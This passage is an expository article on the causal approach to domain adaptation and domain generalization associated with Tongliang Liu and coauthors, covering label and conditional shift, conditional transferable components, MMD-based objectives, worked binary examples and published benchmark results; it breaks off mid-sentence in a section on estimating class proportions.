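# Tongliang Liu's causal approach to domain adaptation and distribution shift

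## Distribution shift and the direction of cause

A classifier learns from examples to predict a label, Y, from a set of features, X. It might predict the object in a photograph from the pixels, or a position inside a building from the strengths of the WiFi signals there. The usual theory assumes that the training examples and the cases met later come from the same probability distribution, but often they do not. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016) mention collections of photographs taken with different cameras, poses and lighting, and WiFi signals whose distribution differs between collection periods. A model fitted to one set of data may rely on regularities that no longer hold in the other.

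Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that tries to correct this. It uses labeled data from a source domain and data from a target domain that follow a different distribution. The target data have no labels in the version treated here. In the causal approach, researchers study which parts of the process that generated the data change between domains, which parts stay fixed, and whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features.

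Tongliang Liu, who has worked on this approach since 2016, directs the Sydney AI Centre at the University of Sydney. He describes his field as trustworthy machine learning and lists causal representation learning (recovering causally meaningful variables from raw data) among his interests. Most of the lectures on his *Academic Talks* page are about learning from noisy labels, meaning training data in which some labels are wrong. The causal work on domain adaptation is joint work. Liu was the third author of the 2016 paper, after Mingming Gong, then a doctoral student at the University of Technology Sydney, and Kun Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-supervised Gong's doctorate. The other authors were Dacheng Tao, Clark Glymour and Bernhard Schölkopf.

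Liu has written little on his own about why causality should make a classifier robust. The closest statement is the summary of an Australian Research Council grant, *Transfer Learning Handling Causally Bilateral Shift* (2022), on which Liu's *Grants Page* names him as lead investigator. Its stated aim is to enable machines to use complex causal structures when they transfer knowledge, which it expects will make transfer easier to understand and trust. In January 2025 he lectured in Hong Kong and Macau on causal discovery, the inference of causal relations from observational data. The Hong Kong abstract, HKBU's *Revealing Causal Information from Data* (2025), cites the cost of randomized experiments as the reason for studying causal discovery and does not mention changing distributions. The evidence for Liu's view is therefore the papers he wrote with others. Gong has been more explicit, writing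 in *Bridging Causality and Learning* (2020) that causal structure carries information about how distributions change and is therefore a tool for generalizing to new ones. Gong counted the 2016 paper among the studies that follow from this idea.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of features and label splits in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X) = P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$$

P(X) describes how often each combination of features occurs, whatever the label. P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label given the features, which a classifier estimates. P(Y) is the share of each class, and P(X|Y) describes how often each combination of features occurs within a class. A distribution shift can change any of these.

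Under covariate shift, P(X) changes between domains while P(Y|X) stays the same. A classifier trained on the source can still do poorly on the target, because with finite data a learning method tends to settle on a simple function that fits well where source examples are plentiful, and the target examples may lie elsewhere. The standard remedy is to weight each source example by the ratio of target density to source density at its features, so that training concentrates on regions where target examples are common. This works only if the source domain covers the target domain, because weighting cannot add kinds of examples that the source lacks.

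Under label shift, which older papers call target shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) generally changes too, since a patient with a given symptom is now more likely to have the disease.

In the hardest case, P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change, so the classes occur in new proportions and their members also look different. Kun Zhang and colleagues named this generalized target shift in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), where they also treated the intermediate case in which only P(X|Y) changes. In both cases they required P(X|Y) to change "with constraints", and the binary example below shows why the constraints are necessary.

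### Independent mechanisms

Labelled source data alone are not enough to determine which kind of shift to expect. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the direction of cause can narrow down the possibilities. Zhang was a co-author, and Schölkopf was later last author on the 2016 paper, so the two works belong to one line of research.

The argument uses two variables, a cause C and an effect E, with no hidden common cause. One process generates the cause, with distribution P(C), and a mechanism P(E|C) turns the cause into the effect. The principle of independent mechanisms holds that P(C) and P(E|C) contain no information about each other, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with gene splicing, the cutting and rejoining of gene transcripts in a cell. Genomic sequences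 have different statistics in different species, but the splicing mechanism may have stayed stable through evolution, so a model that captured the mechanism in one species might still work when applied to another.

The independence usually fails in the backward direction. P(E) and P(C|E) both derive from P(C) and P(E|C), so a change in either P(C) or P(E|C) tends to change both P(E) and P(C|E).

How a distribution shift affects a classifier depends on which variable is the cause. In causal data, the features cause the label (X → Y). P(Y|X) is the mechanism and P(X) is its input, and P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X). If only P(X) changes, the result is covariate shift. If P(Y|X) also changes, no amount of unlabelled target data can show how, because those data only provide information about P(X). Gong and colleagues allow an exception for changes of a very specific form, such as random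 label flipping, which Liu and Tao had studied.

Anticausal data, where the label causes the features (Y → X), are common. In handwriting recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the movement that produces the image. Here the mechanism is P(X|Y) and its input is P(Y), and the two change independently of each other. P(X) and P(Y|X) both depend on P(Y) and P(X|Y), so they usually change together. A shift in the unlabelled target features is therefore evidence of how P(Y|X) has changed.

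Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple example. Let X = Y + N, where Y and the noise N are independent and uniformly distributed. Predicting X from Y is easy because the expected value of X given Y is linear in Y. The expected value of Y given X is nonlinear, and its shape depends heavily on the distribution of Y.

Their paper proves no theorems, and its evidence is indirect. If the argument is right, semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples from the *same* distribution to a labelled training set, should help on anticausal data but not on causal data. They tested this on results that three other groups had already published, after sorting the datasets by causal direction. They also classed datasets as anticausal if a hidden common cause links the label and some feature.

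The results were clearest for regression, where the quantity to be predicted is a number. On all seven datasets judged anticausal, the unlabelled examples reduced the error (p = 0.0156 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test). On the nine causal datasets there was usually little improvement (p = 0.6523). The pattern was similar in classification, but the evidence was thinner because only one of the eight datasets in the first collection and three of the 26 in the second were causal.

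This evidence is encouraging but rather weak. The sorting was a matter of judgement, although the researchers sorted the regression data before the analysis. The p-value of 0.0156 is the smallest that a two-sided test of this kind can produce with seven datasets, but nine datasets without a significant gain do not establish that the gain is zero. None of these experiments involved a shift between domains. They support the premise that domain adaptation uses, which is that P(X) carries information about P(Y|X) in one direction and little in the other.

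The principle also has known exceptions. P(C) and P(E|C) can change together if data collection selects cases based on a common effect of C and E, or if the domains differ in a common cause of the two. The argument also assumes we know which variable is the cause. Liu, Gong and Zhang later worked on detecting the causal direction from data.

### A binary example

Suppose that Y causes a single feature X, and that both take only the values 0 and 1. The mechanism is P(X=1|Y=1) = 0.8 and P(X=1|Y=0) = 0.2. Write p for P(Y=1). Then

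$$P(X=1) = 0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

In the source domain p = 0.5, so P(X=1) = 0.5, and Bayes' rule gives P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In the target domain p is 0.8 and the mechanism does not change. P(X=1) rises to 0.68 and P(Y=1|X=1) to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, so the source classifier's probabilities are wrong in the target domain.

Someone with only unlabelled target data knows only that P(X=1) = 0.68. But the source data supply the mechanism, P(X|Y), and solving 0.68 = 0.2 + 0.6p gives p = 0.8. This gives the new class proportions, and therefore the corrected P(Y|X), without any target labels. The method requires the two classes to produce X=1 at different rates. If both rates were 0.5, P(X=1) would be 0.5 for every p, so p could not be recovered from it.

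The source table is symmetric, so the same numbers fit the reverse direction, X → Y, equally well, with P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8 as the mechanism. If P(X=1) rises to 0.68 in this case, the independence principle gives no reason to change P(Y|X), so the right prediction for X = 1 remains 0.8.

| | Source | Target if Y → X, only P(Y) changed | Target if X → Y, only P(X) changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X=1) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
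| P(Y=1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| P(Y=1 given X=0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The two readings have the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data, and differ only in the assumed direction of cause. That assumption determines whether an example with X = 0 belongs to class 0 with probability 0.8 or 0.5.

The example also shows the problem with letting P(X|Y) change freely. Suppose p stays at 0.5 in the target domain, but the mechanism changes to P(X=1|Y=1) = 0.96 and P(X=1|Y=0) = 0.4. Then P(X=1) is again 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68, but P(Y=1|X=1) falls below its source value to about 0.71, whereas label shift would have raised it to 0.94. Both shifts give the same distribution of target features, so we cannot tell from those features which one occurred. Knowing that Y causes X is not enough when both P(Y) and P(X|Y) change, and some limit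 on how the mechanism can change has to come from outside the data.

### The 2013 method and its restriction

In their 2013 paper Zhang and colleagues proposed such a limit. Their method for the hard case, which later papers call GeTarS after generalized target shift, lets each feature shift and rescale within each class. If a source example has label y, its j-th feature x_j becomes

$$a_j(y)\,x_j + b_j(y)$$

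where a_j(y) stretches or shrinks the feature and b_j(y) moves it up or down. Statisticians call this a location-scale transformation. It would suit WiFi readings that, at a given position, all came out somewhat weaker and more scattered in the afternoon than in the morning. The method also gives every source example of class y a weight β(y), the ratio of that class's share in the target domain to its share in the source domain. In the binary example under label shift, β(1) = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and β(0) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

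Since a, b and β are not known in advance, the method searches for values that make the distribution of the transformed and reweighted source features match that of the target features. It then trains the classifier on the adjusted source data, whose labels are known. The search requires a measure of how far apart the two sets of features are. Estimating and comparing their densities works poorly when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues used kernel embeddings, which represent each distribution by a single average.

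The distance that goes with this representation is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, and the 2016 paper relies on it too. For two distributions P and Q its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \left\| \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\psi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\psi(z)] \right\|^2$$

Here ψ is a feature map that turns each data point into a long, possibly infinite list of numbers, and 𝔼 is the average. If ψ(x) were just x, the formula would compare means. Adding x² to the list would bring in the variances. A rich enough list captures every difference between two distributions, so the MMD is zero only if P and Q are the same. Kernels with this property are called characteristic, and the Gaussian kernel is one.

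One never has to write the list down. A kernel k(x, z) returns the inner product of ψ(x) and ψ(z) directly, and the square expands into

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]$$

with x and x′ drawn independently from P, and z and z′ from Q. Averages over pairs of data points estimate all three terms. For the binary feature ψ(x) = x is already enough, because the mean fixes the distribution. The squared MMD between the reweighted source and the target is then (0.2 + 0.6p − 0.68)², which reaches zero at p = 0.8. Minimizing it is the same calculation as solving the equation above, in a form that also works for many features at once.

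The weakness of the 2013 method is its assumption that a location-scale transformation can carry every feature over to the target domain. Gong and colleagues objected that many real features are too noisy for this or do not match well after any such transformation. Because the method fits all the features jointly, a mismatch in one feature that a and b cannot correct may also distort the estimated class weights. *Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019), a later paper on domain adaptation, describes the 2016 method as a component-wise version of the same transformation that avoids the noisy features. The 2016 method still assumes that Y causes X, but it looks for combinations of features that do transfer.

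## The 2016 method: conditional transferable components

Gong and colleagues choose a small number of feature combinations and estimate how to adjust them in the same optimization. The method has two versions. The first uses conditional invariant components (CIC), whose distribution within each class is the same in both domains. The second uses conditional transferable components (CTC), whose distribution within each class becomes the same after a shift and a rescaling. Both versions also estimate the class proportions of the target domain.

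### The objective

The method replaces each example's D features with d linear combinations of them, WᵀX, where W is a D × d matrix with WᵀW = I. This constraint means the columns of W have length one and are at right angles to each other, which keeps the combinations from repeating the same information.

With labels in both domains, one could choose W by comparing P(WᵀX|Y) class by class. Unlabelled target data show only the overall distribution of WᵀX, so the method builds an overall distribution from the source to compare with it, by mixing the source classes in new proportions:

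$$P^{new}(W^\top X) = \sum_y \beta(y)\,P^S(y)\,P^S(W^\top X\,|\,y)$$

S marks the source domain and T the target, and β(y) is the class weight familiar from the 2013 method. An average under P^new is just a weighted average over source examples, so the squared MMD between P^new and the target distribution is

$$J^{ci} = \left\| \mathbb{E}_S[\beta(Y)\,\psi(W^\top X)] - \mathbb{E}_T[\psi(W^\top X)] \right\|^2$$

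CIC minimizes this quantity over W and β. The kernel has to be characteristic, and Gong and colleagues use the Gaussian one.

CTC adds a scale a(Y) and a shift b(Y) for each class and each combination:

$$J^{ct} = \left\| \mathbb{E}_S[\beta(Y)\,\psi(a(Y)\circ W^\top X + b(Y))] - \mathbb{E}_T[\psi(W^\top X)] \right\|^2$$

The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The printed version of this formula lacks the first ψ, so it subtracts a vector of kernel features from a vector of ordinary ones. The finite-sample version, which the algorithm minimizes, includes that ψ. A penalty keeps the scales near 1 and the shifts near 0. The penalty is ten times weaker on the shifts because Gong and colleagues found that class distributions usually change more in location than in scale.

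A small MMD does not make a combination useful. Pure noise with the same distribution in both domains would match perfectly and tell us nothing about the label. For this reason the full objective has an optional term that estimates, on the source data, how much of the variation in the label the components leave unexplained:

$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[L\,(\tilde K + n\varepsilon I)^{-1}\right]$$

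L is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of source labels, K̃ is the corresponding matrix for the transformed source features, n is the number of source examples, and ε = 0.01 keeps the inverse stable. The paper's name for this term is target information preservation (TIP), where "target" means the label. CTC-TIP is CTC with this term.

Since β, a and b depend only on the class, C classes require C weights, C × d scales and C × d shifts. The algorithm writes each weight as α_c divided by the source share of class c, so that the α's are the estimated target proportions. They cannot be negative and must sum to one. It then cycles through three updates:

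1. With W, a and b fixed, it solves for the class proportions by quadratic programming.
2. With the proportions, a and b fixed, it improves W by conjugate gradient steps on the Grassmann manifold, the set of all d-dimensional subspaces of the feature space, which preserves the constraint on W.
3. With W and the proportions fixed, it improves a and b by ordinary conjugate gradient steps. CIC skips this update.

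Finally, a support vector machine (for classification) or kernel ridge regression (for regression) learns from the transformed source examples, weighted by β.

The objective is not convex in W, so the algorithm can miss the best W. The guarantee in the paper's Theorem 3 covers only the class proportions. For whatever W the algorithm finds, the MMD at the estimated proportions approaches the lowest value that any proportions could give as the target sample and each class's source sample grow.

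### When matching the features is enough

The method matches only the overall feature distributions, but a classifier needs the class distributions to match. Theorem 1 gives conditions under which matching the overall distributions also matches the class distributions.

W must be non-trivial, meaning that the class distributions P(WᵀX|Y=c) are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, they only need to differ. For the second, stronger condition, we form a weighted combination of the source and target distributions for each class, using any weights, including negative ones. The resulting functions, one per class, must also be linearly independent unless they are zero. Under these conditions, if P^new equals the target distribution of WᵀX, every class has the same distribution of WᵀX in both domains, and the estimated class proportions are the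 true ones.

The proof is short. If the overall distributions match, then

$$\sum_c \left[P^{new}(c)\,P^S(W^\top X|c) - P^T(c)\,P^T(W^\top X|c)\right] = 0$$

Each bracket combines the source and target distributions of a single class. By assumption, any nonzero brackets would be linearly independent and so could not add up to zero. Every bracket is therefore zero. Integrating a bracket over all feature values leaves P^new(c) = P^T(c), and dividing the bracket by this proportion shows that the class's source and target distributions agree. *Transfer Learning with Label Noise* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to source data in which some labels are wrong.

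The condition requires that a change in one class cannot hide a change in another. This is hard to satisfy for the binary feature in the previous section. Any distribution over two values is a weighted combination of any two different ones, so the condition fails if the mechanism changes for even one class. It is easier to satisfy with continuous features. For example, distinct Gaussian distributions are always linearly independent, so the condition holds if two classes have four different Gaussian distributions across the two domains. But nobody can check the condition without target labels, because it depends on the class distributions in the target domain.

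Later methods still assume linear independence in some form. *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (2021) requires the target class distributions to be linearly independent. It also assumes that its learned map pairs each source class with the right target class, which typically holds when a class looks similar in the two domains. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) still relies on linearly independent class distributions to identify the target distribution without labels.

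### The bound and the class swap

Real data never match exactly. Theorem 2 deals with approximate matches between two classes, 0 and 1, and measures the discrepancy in class c by

$$\Delta_c = P^{new}(c)\,\mathbb{E}_S[\psi(W^\top X)\,|\,c] - P^T(c)\,\mathbb{E}_T[\psi(W^\top X)\,|\,c]$$

The algorithm can compute J = ‖Δ₀ + Δ₁‖², in which the discrepancies of the two classes are added together. The squared MMD between the joint distributions of components and label is ‖Δ₀‖² + ‖Δ₁‖², if the label kernel is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise. This is the quantity that has to be small, and it is not computable without target labels. With θ for the angle between Δ₀ and Δ₁,

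$$J = \|\Delta_0\|^2 + \|\Delta_1\|^2 + 2\,\|\Delta_0\|\,\|\Delta_1\|\cos\theta$$

If θ is at most 90 degrees, the last term is zero or positive, so ‖Δ₀‖² + ‖Δ₁‖² ≤ J. If θ is larger, the discrepancies partly cancel. However long Δ₁ is, the sum Δ₀ + Δ₁ cannot be shorter than the distance from Δ₀ to the line through Δ₁, which is ‖Δ₀‖ sin θ. Hence ‖Δ₀‖² ≤ J/sin²θ. The same holds for Δ₁, and adding the two inequalities gives

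$$\|\Delta_0\|^2 + \|\Delta_1\|^2 \le \frac{2J}{\sin^2\theta}$$

The factor in front of J is about 2.7 at 120 degrees and 66 at 170 degrees, and at 180 degrees there is no bound.

This result is only loosely linked to a classifier's error. A lemma in the paper bounds the target error by the error on the reweighted source plus the variation distance between the joint distributions. Gong and colleagues then use the MMD instead because the variation distance is hard to calculate, but a small MMD does not guarantee a small variation distance. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) restates Theorem 2 as a direct bound on the difference in error, which the lemma and the theorem together do not establish.

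The 180-degree case occurs, for example, when two equally common classes swap distributions between domains. Suppose a feature has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred in the source domain on +2 for class 1 and −2 for class 0, and these centres are swapped in the target domain. The feature's overall distribution does not change, so J = 0 without any reweighting, while Δ₀ = −Δ₁ and neither is zero. A classifier that predicts class 1 for positive values is right on about 98% of source examples but only about 2% of target examples. If the classes were not equally common, the algorithm could still match the overall distributions by giving each class the other's proportion, so the swap could be detected only with target labels.

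Gong and colleagues argue that such cancellation is common when X causes Y and rare when Y causes X. In causal data, P(X) can stay fixed while P(Y|X) changes, which forces the class distributions to change in ways that offset each other. In anticausal data, P(X|Y=1) and P(X|Y=0) would have to change together in this way for no particular reason.

This is plausible for an exact swap, but the independence principle does not fully justify it. The principle separates P(Y) from P(X|Y), but it does not imply that the classes change independently of each other. A new camera, for example, changes the pictures of every class at once. The algorithm also chooses W to make J small, so it will favor a projection in which the discrepancies happen to cancel, even if such projections are rare. Later researchers call such features label-flipping and use several source domains to find them.

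### Comparison with domain invariant projection

Domain invariant projection (DIP), a method from 2013, also minimizes the MMD over orthonormal projections, but without class weights. If P(Y) is the same in both domains, CIC reduces to DIP. Researchers designed methods like DIP for covariate shift, where matching P(WᵀX) is safe because P(Y|X) does not change. Theorem 1 also justifies this matching for anticausal data, provided the class proportions stay the same.

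When the class proportions change, the two methods can choose different features. Gong and colleagues show this with an example that has two features and two classes. The share of class 1 rises from 0.5 in the source to 0.8 in the target. Within each class, X₁ has the same distribution in both domains. X₂ also stays the same in class 2, but its mean in class 1 moves from 3 to 4. A method that selects features for conditional invariance should therefore choose X₁.

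| Squared MMD | X₁ (conditionally invariant) | X₂ (not invariant) | Feature selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIP | 0.0772 | 0.0238 | X₂ |
| CIC | 0.000225 | 0.0644 | X₁ |

The overall distribution of X₁ changes only because the class proportions changed, but DIP penalizes X₁ for that change. After CIC reweights the classes, the discrepancy in X₁ almost vanishes.

A larger simulation used two classes with ten Gaussian features. To create the target domain, Gong and colleagues shifted and rescaled five features separately in each class, applied an affine transformation to another two, and left three unchanged. The source classes were equally common, and the target share of class 1 ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. DIP's error grew as the share moved away from 0.5, while CIC did well throughout. DIP was slightly better when the proportions had hardly changed, because estimating β introduces random error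 that DIP avoids.

Another run kept the proportions equal in both domains and varied the number of components, d, from 1 to 9. CTC beat DIP once d exceeded 4. This fits the design, since only three features were unaltered and a larger d forces DIP to use altered ones. The 2013 method, GeTarS, did poorly because no shift and rescaling could match the two affine-transformed features. The researchers built the data to contain the kinds of change the algorithm corrects, so these simulations show that it works when its assumptions roughly hold.

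### Results on real data

For object recognition, Gong and colleagues used Office-Caltech, which contains images from ten categories in four domains: Amazon product pictures (A), webcam pictures (W), pictures from a digital SLR camera (D) and the Caltech-256 collection (C). They tested nine source-target pairs. For WiFi localization, the task was to place a device on one of 119 grid positions in the hallways of an academic building. Three tasks transferred between periods of data collection (t1, t2 and t3), and three transferred between devices, in different hallways. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within three metres of the true position.

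The table gives accuracies in percent, as published in 2016. The best rival is the strongest method other than CTC and CTC-TIP. DIP-CC is a version of DIP that encourages examples of the same class to cluster. Surrogate kernels are an earlier method for this WiFi dataset.

| Task | No adaptation | DIP | GeTarS | CTC | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, W→D | 70.7 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 94.3 | 91.7 (DIP-CC) |
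| Images, C→A | 51.8 | 55.7 | 56.9 | 58.1 | 58.7 (DIP-CC) |
| Images, C→D | 54.1 | 60.5 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 61.2 (DIP-CC) |
| WiFi, t1→t2 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 (DIP-CC) |
| WiFi, t1→t3 | 76.4 | 84.2 | 90.6 | 94.8 | 95.0 (surrogate kernels) |
| WiFi, t2→t3 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 87.9 | 85.8 (surrogate kernels) |
| WiFi, hallway1 | 60.0 | 77.5 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 84.4 (GeTarS) |
| WiFi, hallway2 | 49.4 | 78.5 | 77.4 | 87.7 | 78.5 (DIP) |
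| WiFi, hallway3 | 48.4 | 75.1 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 80.6 (GeTarS) |

CTC or CTC-TIP came first on 11 of the 15 tasks, and the table includes all four tasks where another method did better. Averaged over the nine image tasks, accuracy was 44.8% without adaptation, 53.9% with DIP and 55.9% with CTC, so most of the gain there came from matching projected features, which DIP does too. The device transfers are stronger evidence for CTC. It both projects and rescales, and in all three hallways it beat DIP, which doesn't rescale, and GeTarS, which doesn't project, although in hallway3 its lead over GeTarS was smaller than the spread between repetitions.

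These results are weak evidence for the reweighting by β, the step that separates CIC from DIP. Gong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the shift and scale step, and acknowledge that class proportions changed only slightly in both datasets. The reweighting therefore had little to correct. Two of the paper's three reviewers, whose comments the conference put online, had asked for measurements of how the proportions changed.

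Yu and colleagues came closer to such a test by resampling the WiFi data so that the proportions did change. CIC beat DIP by about four points on each transfer between time periods (for example, 75.5% against 71.4% on t1→t2). Across devices, it beat DIP in hallway1 and did slightly worse in the other two, with large variation between runs. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers had also corrupted 20 to 40% of the source labels, and in their simulations CIC's estimates of the class proportions were inaccurate once more than a tenth of the labels were wrong. They thought the device results were poor because the linear projection was too simple for those signals, and they later applied the matching inside neural networks.

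One reviewer was worried about tuning. In the WiFi experiments, Gong and colleagues chose the kernel width, the regularization and the number of components using a very small subset of the target domain. This requires some target labels, which the method is supposed to do without. One would also need a few target labels to notice a class swap. *Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (2017), which repeated the experiment with a new method, describes the competing methods as tuned in the same way. If so, the comparison was fair, but the scores are still somewhat optimistic for a setting with no target labels.

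Two reviewers also wanted evidence that the information term helps. In the published scores, CTC-TIP beat plain CTC on only four of the 15 tasks, which suggests the term does not help much.

The request for deep features, which are taken from a trained neural network, turned out to matter most. The 2016 image experiments used bags of visual words, which describe a picture by counting small visual patterns. In the 2017 paper, a classifier using deep features scored 84.8% on A→C without any adaptation, where CTC had reached 48.6%. It scored 96.2% on W→D, also above CTC. Adapting with the new method still raised the average over twelve tasks from 83.9% to 89.0%.

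The same paper reports 98 to 99% on the WiFi hallways, against 82 to 88% for CTC, but it counts predictions within six metres as correct there, so the scores may not be comparable. CTC's 2016 results were still better on the transfers from t1 to t3 and from t2 to t3.

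## Unseen domains and independent tests of conditional invariance

The 2016 method needs unlabelled data from the target domain, but a model often has to be ready before any such data exist. For example, a diagnostic model trained on cell samples from earlier patients has to work on the next patient, whose mix of cell types may differ. If each patient is a domain, this is a domain generalization problem, in which a model is trained on several labelled source domains without any data from the target domain.

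Having labels in every source domain removes one difficulty of the 2016 setting, because one can estimate the distribution of a representation h(X) within each class and compare it directly across domains. This comparison needs no linear independence condition, and a change in one class cannot hide a change in another, as it did in the class swap. But source data cannot establish that P(h(X)|Y) will be the same in the target. If all the source hospitals use the same scanner, a feature that depends on the scanner will look invariant, even though it would change at a hospital with a different scanner. Without target data, one also cannot estimate the target's class proportions.

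### Matching each class across the sources

Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, developed a kernel method for this setting. Liu was the fourth of the five authors. The representation is h(x) = Wᵀφ(x), where φ is a kernel feature map, so h can be nonlinear in the original features. Write μ_c^s for the average of φ over class c in source domain s, and μ̄_c for the mean of these averages over the M source domains. The first term of the objective measures how far each class moves between domains:

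$$\Psi^{con} = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M} \left\| \mu_c^s - \bar\mu_c \right\|^2$$

With two source domains, this is a quarter of the squared MMD between them, summed over the classes. (The algorithm computes the distances after applying W.)

A class with few examples gives a poor estimate of its own average, and the first term can then overfit. The second term therefore compares whole domains, after giving each of the C classes the same weight 1/C so that differences in class proportions drop out:

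$$\Psi^{prior} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M} \left\| \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \left(\mu_c^s - \bar\mu_c\right) \right\|^2$$

This cannot exceed Ψ^con/C, so it is zero whenever the first term is. In practice, it puts extra weight on shifts that all classes share, such as the effect of a new camera.

A constant representation would make both terms zero, so the objective must also favor keeping information about the label. Li and colleagues therefore draw on Fisher discriminant analysis, which separates classes while keeping each one compact. They maximize the ratio of the scatter between classes to a weighted sum of Ψ^con, Ψ^prior and the scatter within classes. They solve this as an eigenvalue problem, which avoids the alternating search of the 2016 algorithm. They choose the weights on held-out source data, so tuning requires no target labels.

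If h(X) has the same distribution within each class in every domain, and the classes occur in the same proportions in the target as in the pooled sources, then the joint distribution of h(X) and Y is also the same. If the proportions change, this is no longer guaranteed. The paper argues that the proportions matter little when h(X) is highly correlated with the label. In the binary example, where the feature is fairly weak, raising the share of class 1 from 0.5 to 0.8 moved P(Y=1|X=0) from 0.2 to 0.5. If X=1 instead occurred with probability 0.99 in class 1 and 0.01 in the other class, the same change would move it only from 0.01 to about 0.04, and no prediction would change.

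The method had the best or joint best accuracy on nine of ten tasks in each of two image collections. When the PASCAL VOC photographs were the target, for example, it reached 65.7%, against 58.6% for the best competitor. The competitors all used features from a pre-trained network without retraining it.

Later in 2018, *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, by Li, Tian and colleagues, again including Liu, introduced the neural version, which learns the representation directly from images. The network has one discriminator per class, a small classifier that predicts which source domain an example of that class came from. Training improves the discriminators while adjusting the representation to make their predictions worse. A gradient-reversal layer does this in a single pass by leaving the signal unchanged on the way forward and multiplying the gradient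 by −1 on the way back. One further discriminator covers all classes together, with examples weighted so that every class counts equally.

For a fixed representation, the best possible discriminator assigns domain m the probability P^m/(P¹ + … + P^M) at each point. Substituting this into the discriminator's expected log-likelihood gives

$$-M\log M + M\cdot \mathrm{JSD}(P^1,\dots,P^M)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the M distributions from their mean. It is zero only when they are all equal, so a representation that minimizes it has the same distribution in every source domain. The result assumes an ideal discriminator, which real training only approximates.

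The researchers tested the network on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, holding out each style in turn. Its accuracy averaged 68.9% over the four styles. A network trained on the pooled sources without adjustment averaged 65.3%, and one that matched only the overall feature distributions averaged 67.6%. The per-class discriminators alone averaged 69.3%, slightly better than the full method, so the additional discriminator did not help on this dataset.

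### Comparison with ordinary training

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled source data with no adjustment for domains, was a stronger competitor than the 2018 results suggest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared published methods on a common benchmark, DomainBed, and included the neural version under the name CDANN. They gave each method the same network and a comparable tuning effort. They argued that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since its users have no target labels to tune on. When they chose settings on held-out source data, carefully trained ERM matched or beat the specialized methods on average, and CDANN did not outperform it.

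*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes up the idea of conditional invariant components from the 2016 paper and tests the same constraint in a different implementation. None of its four authors worked on the papers with Liu. Their basic method, the conditional invariant penalty (CIP), minimizes the average error on the sources plus a penalty for differences in class distributions between each pair of source domains. It measures those differences by the MMD or by comparing means, without discriminators.

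On its own, CIP did no better than ERM on their two datasets with natural shifts. Camelyon17 contains image patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumour cells in patches from a hospital not used in training. CIP reached 71.1% and ERM 70.3%, with standard deviations of 12.5 and 6.4 points over ten runs. On DomainNet, which the researchers reduced to telling furniture from mammals in six visual styles, CIP averaged 80.3% over the six targets and ERM averaged 80.5%.

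Wu and colleagues give two reasons why invariance across the sources may not be enough. One is that a handful of domains may not reveal all the ways the features can change. They analyse a model in which the label causes the features, the noise is Gaussian and each domain shifts the class means along certain directions. Invariance across the sources then limits the change in the target only if the target's shifts lie along directions in which the sources also vary enough. When the shifts are random, the number of source domains must grow at least in proportion to the number of directions. PACS has only three source domains for each target, and nobody knows how many directions of change separate photographs from sketches.

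The other reason is that the constraint discards useful features. In an experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the label was whether the person was smiling, and the researchers made some of the pictures black and white so that colour correlated with smiling. The correlation was −0.8, −0.6 and 0.6 in the three source domains and 0.8 in the target. Colour would have helped in the target, but its relation to the label varied among the sources, so the constraint kept CIP from using it. CIP reached 76.6%, against 77.2% for ERM and 87.3% for a method, described below, that could use colour.

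The loss can be small. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of their model, the gap between the best invariant classifier and the best classifier of any kind shrinks exponentially as the number of features that do not shift grows. They see conditional invariance mainly as a component of other methods and develop three uses for it. All three require unlabelled target data, so they belong to domain adaptation rather than domain generalization.

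### Correcting the class proportions

The first use is to estimate the target's class proportions, as the 2016 method did, but with a representation that the labelled sources have already selected. One trains a CIP classifier and records, on a source domain, the joint probability C_ij that an example belongs to class j and the classifier assigns it to class i. One then records the share μ_i of target examples that it assigns to class i. If the classifier uses only invariant components, its error rates within each class are the same in both domains, so

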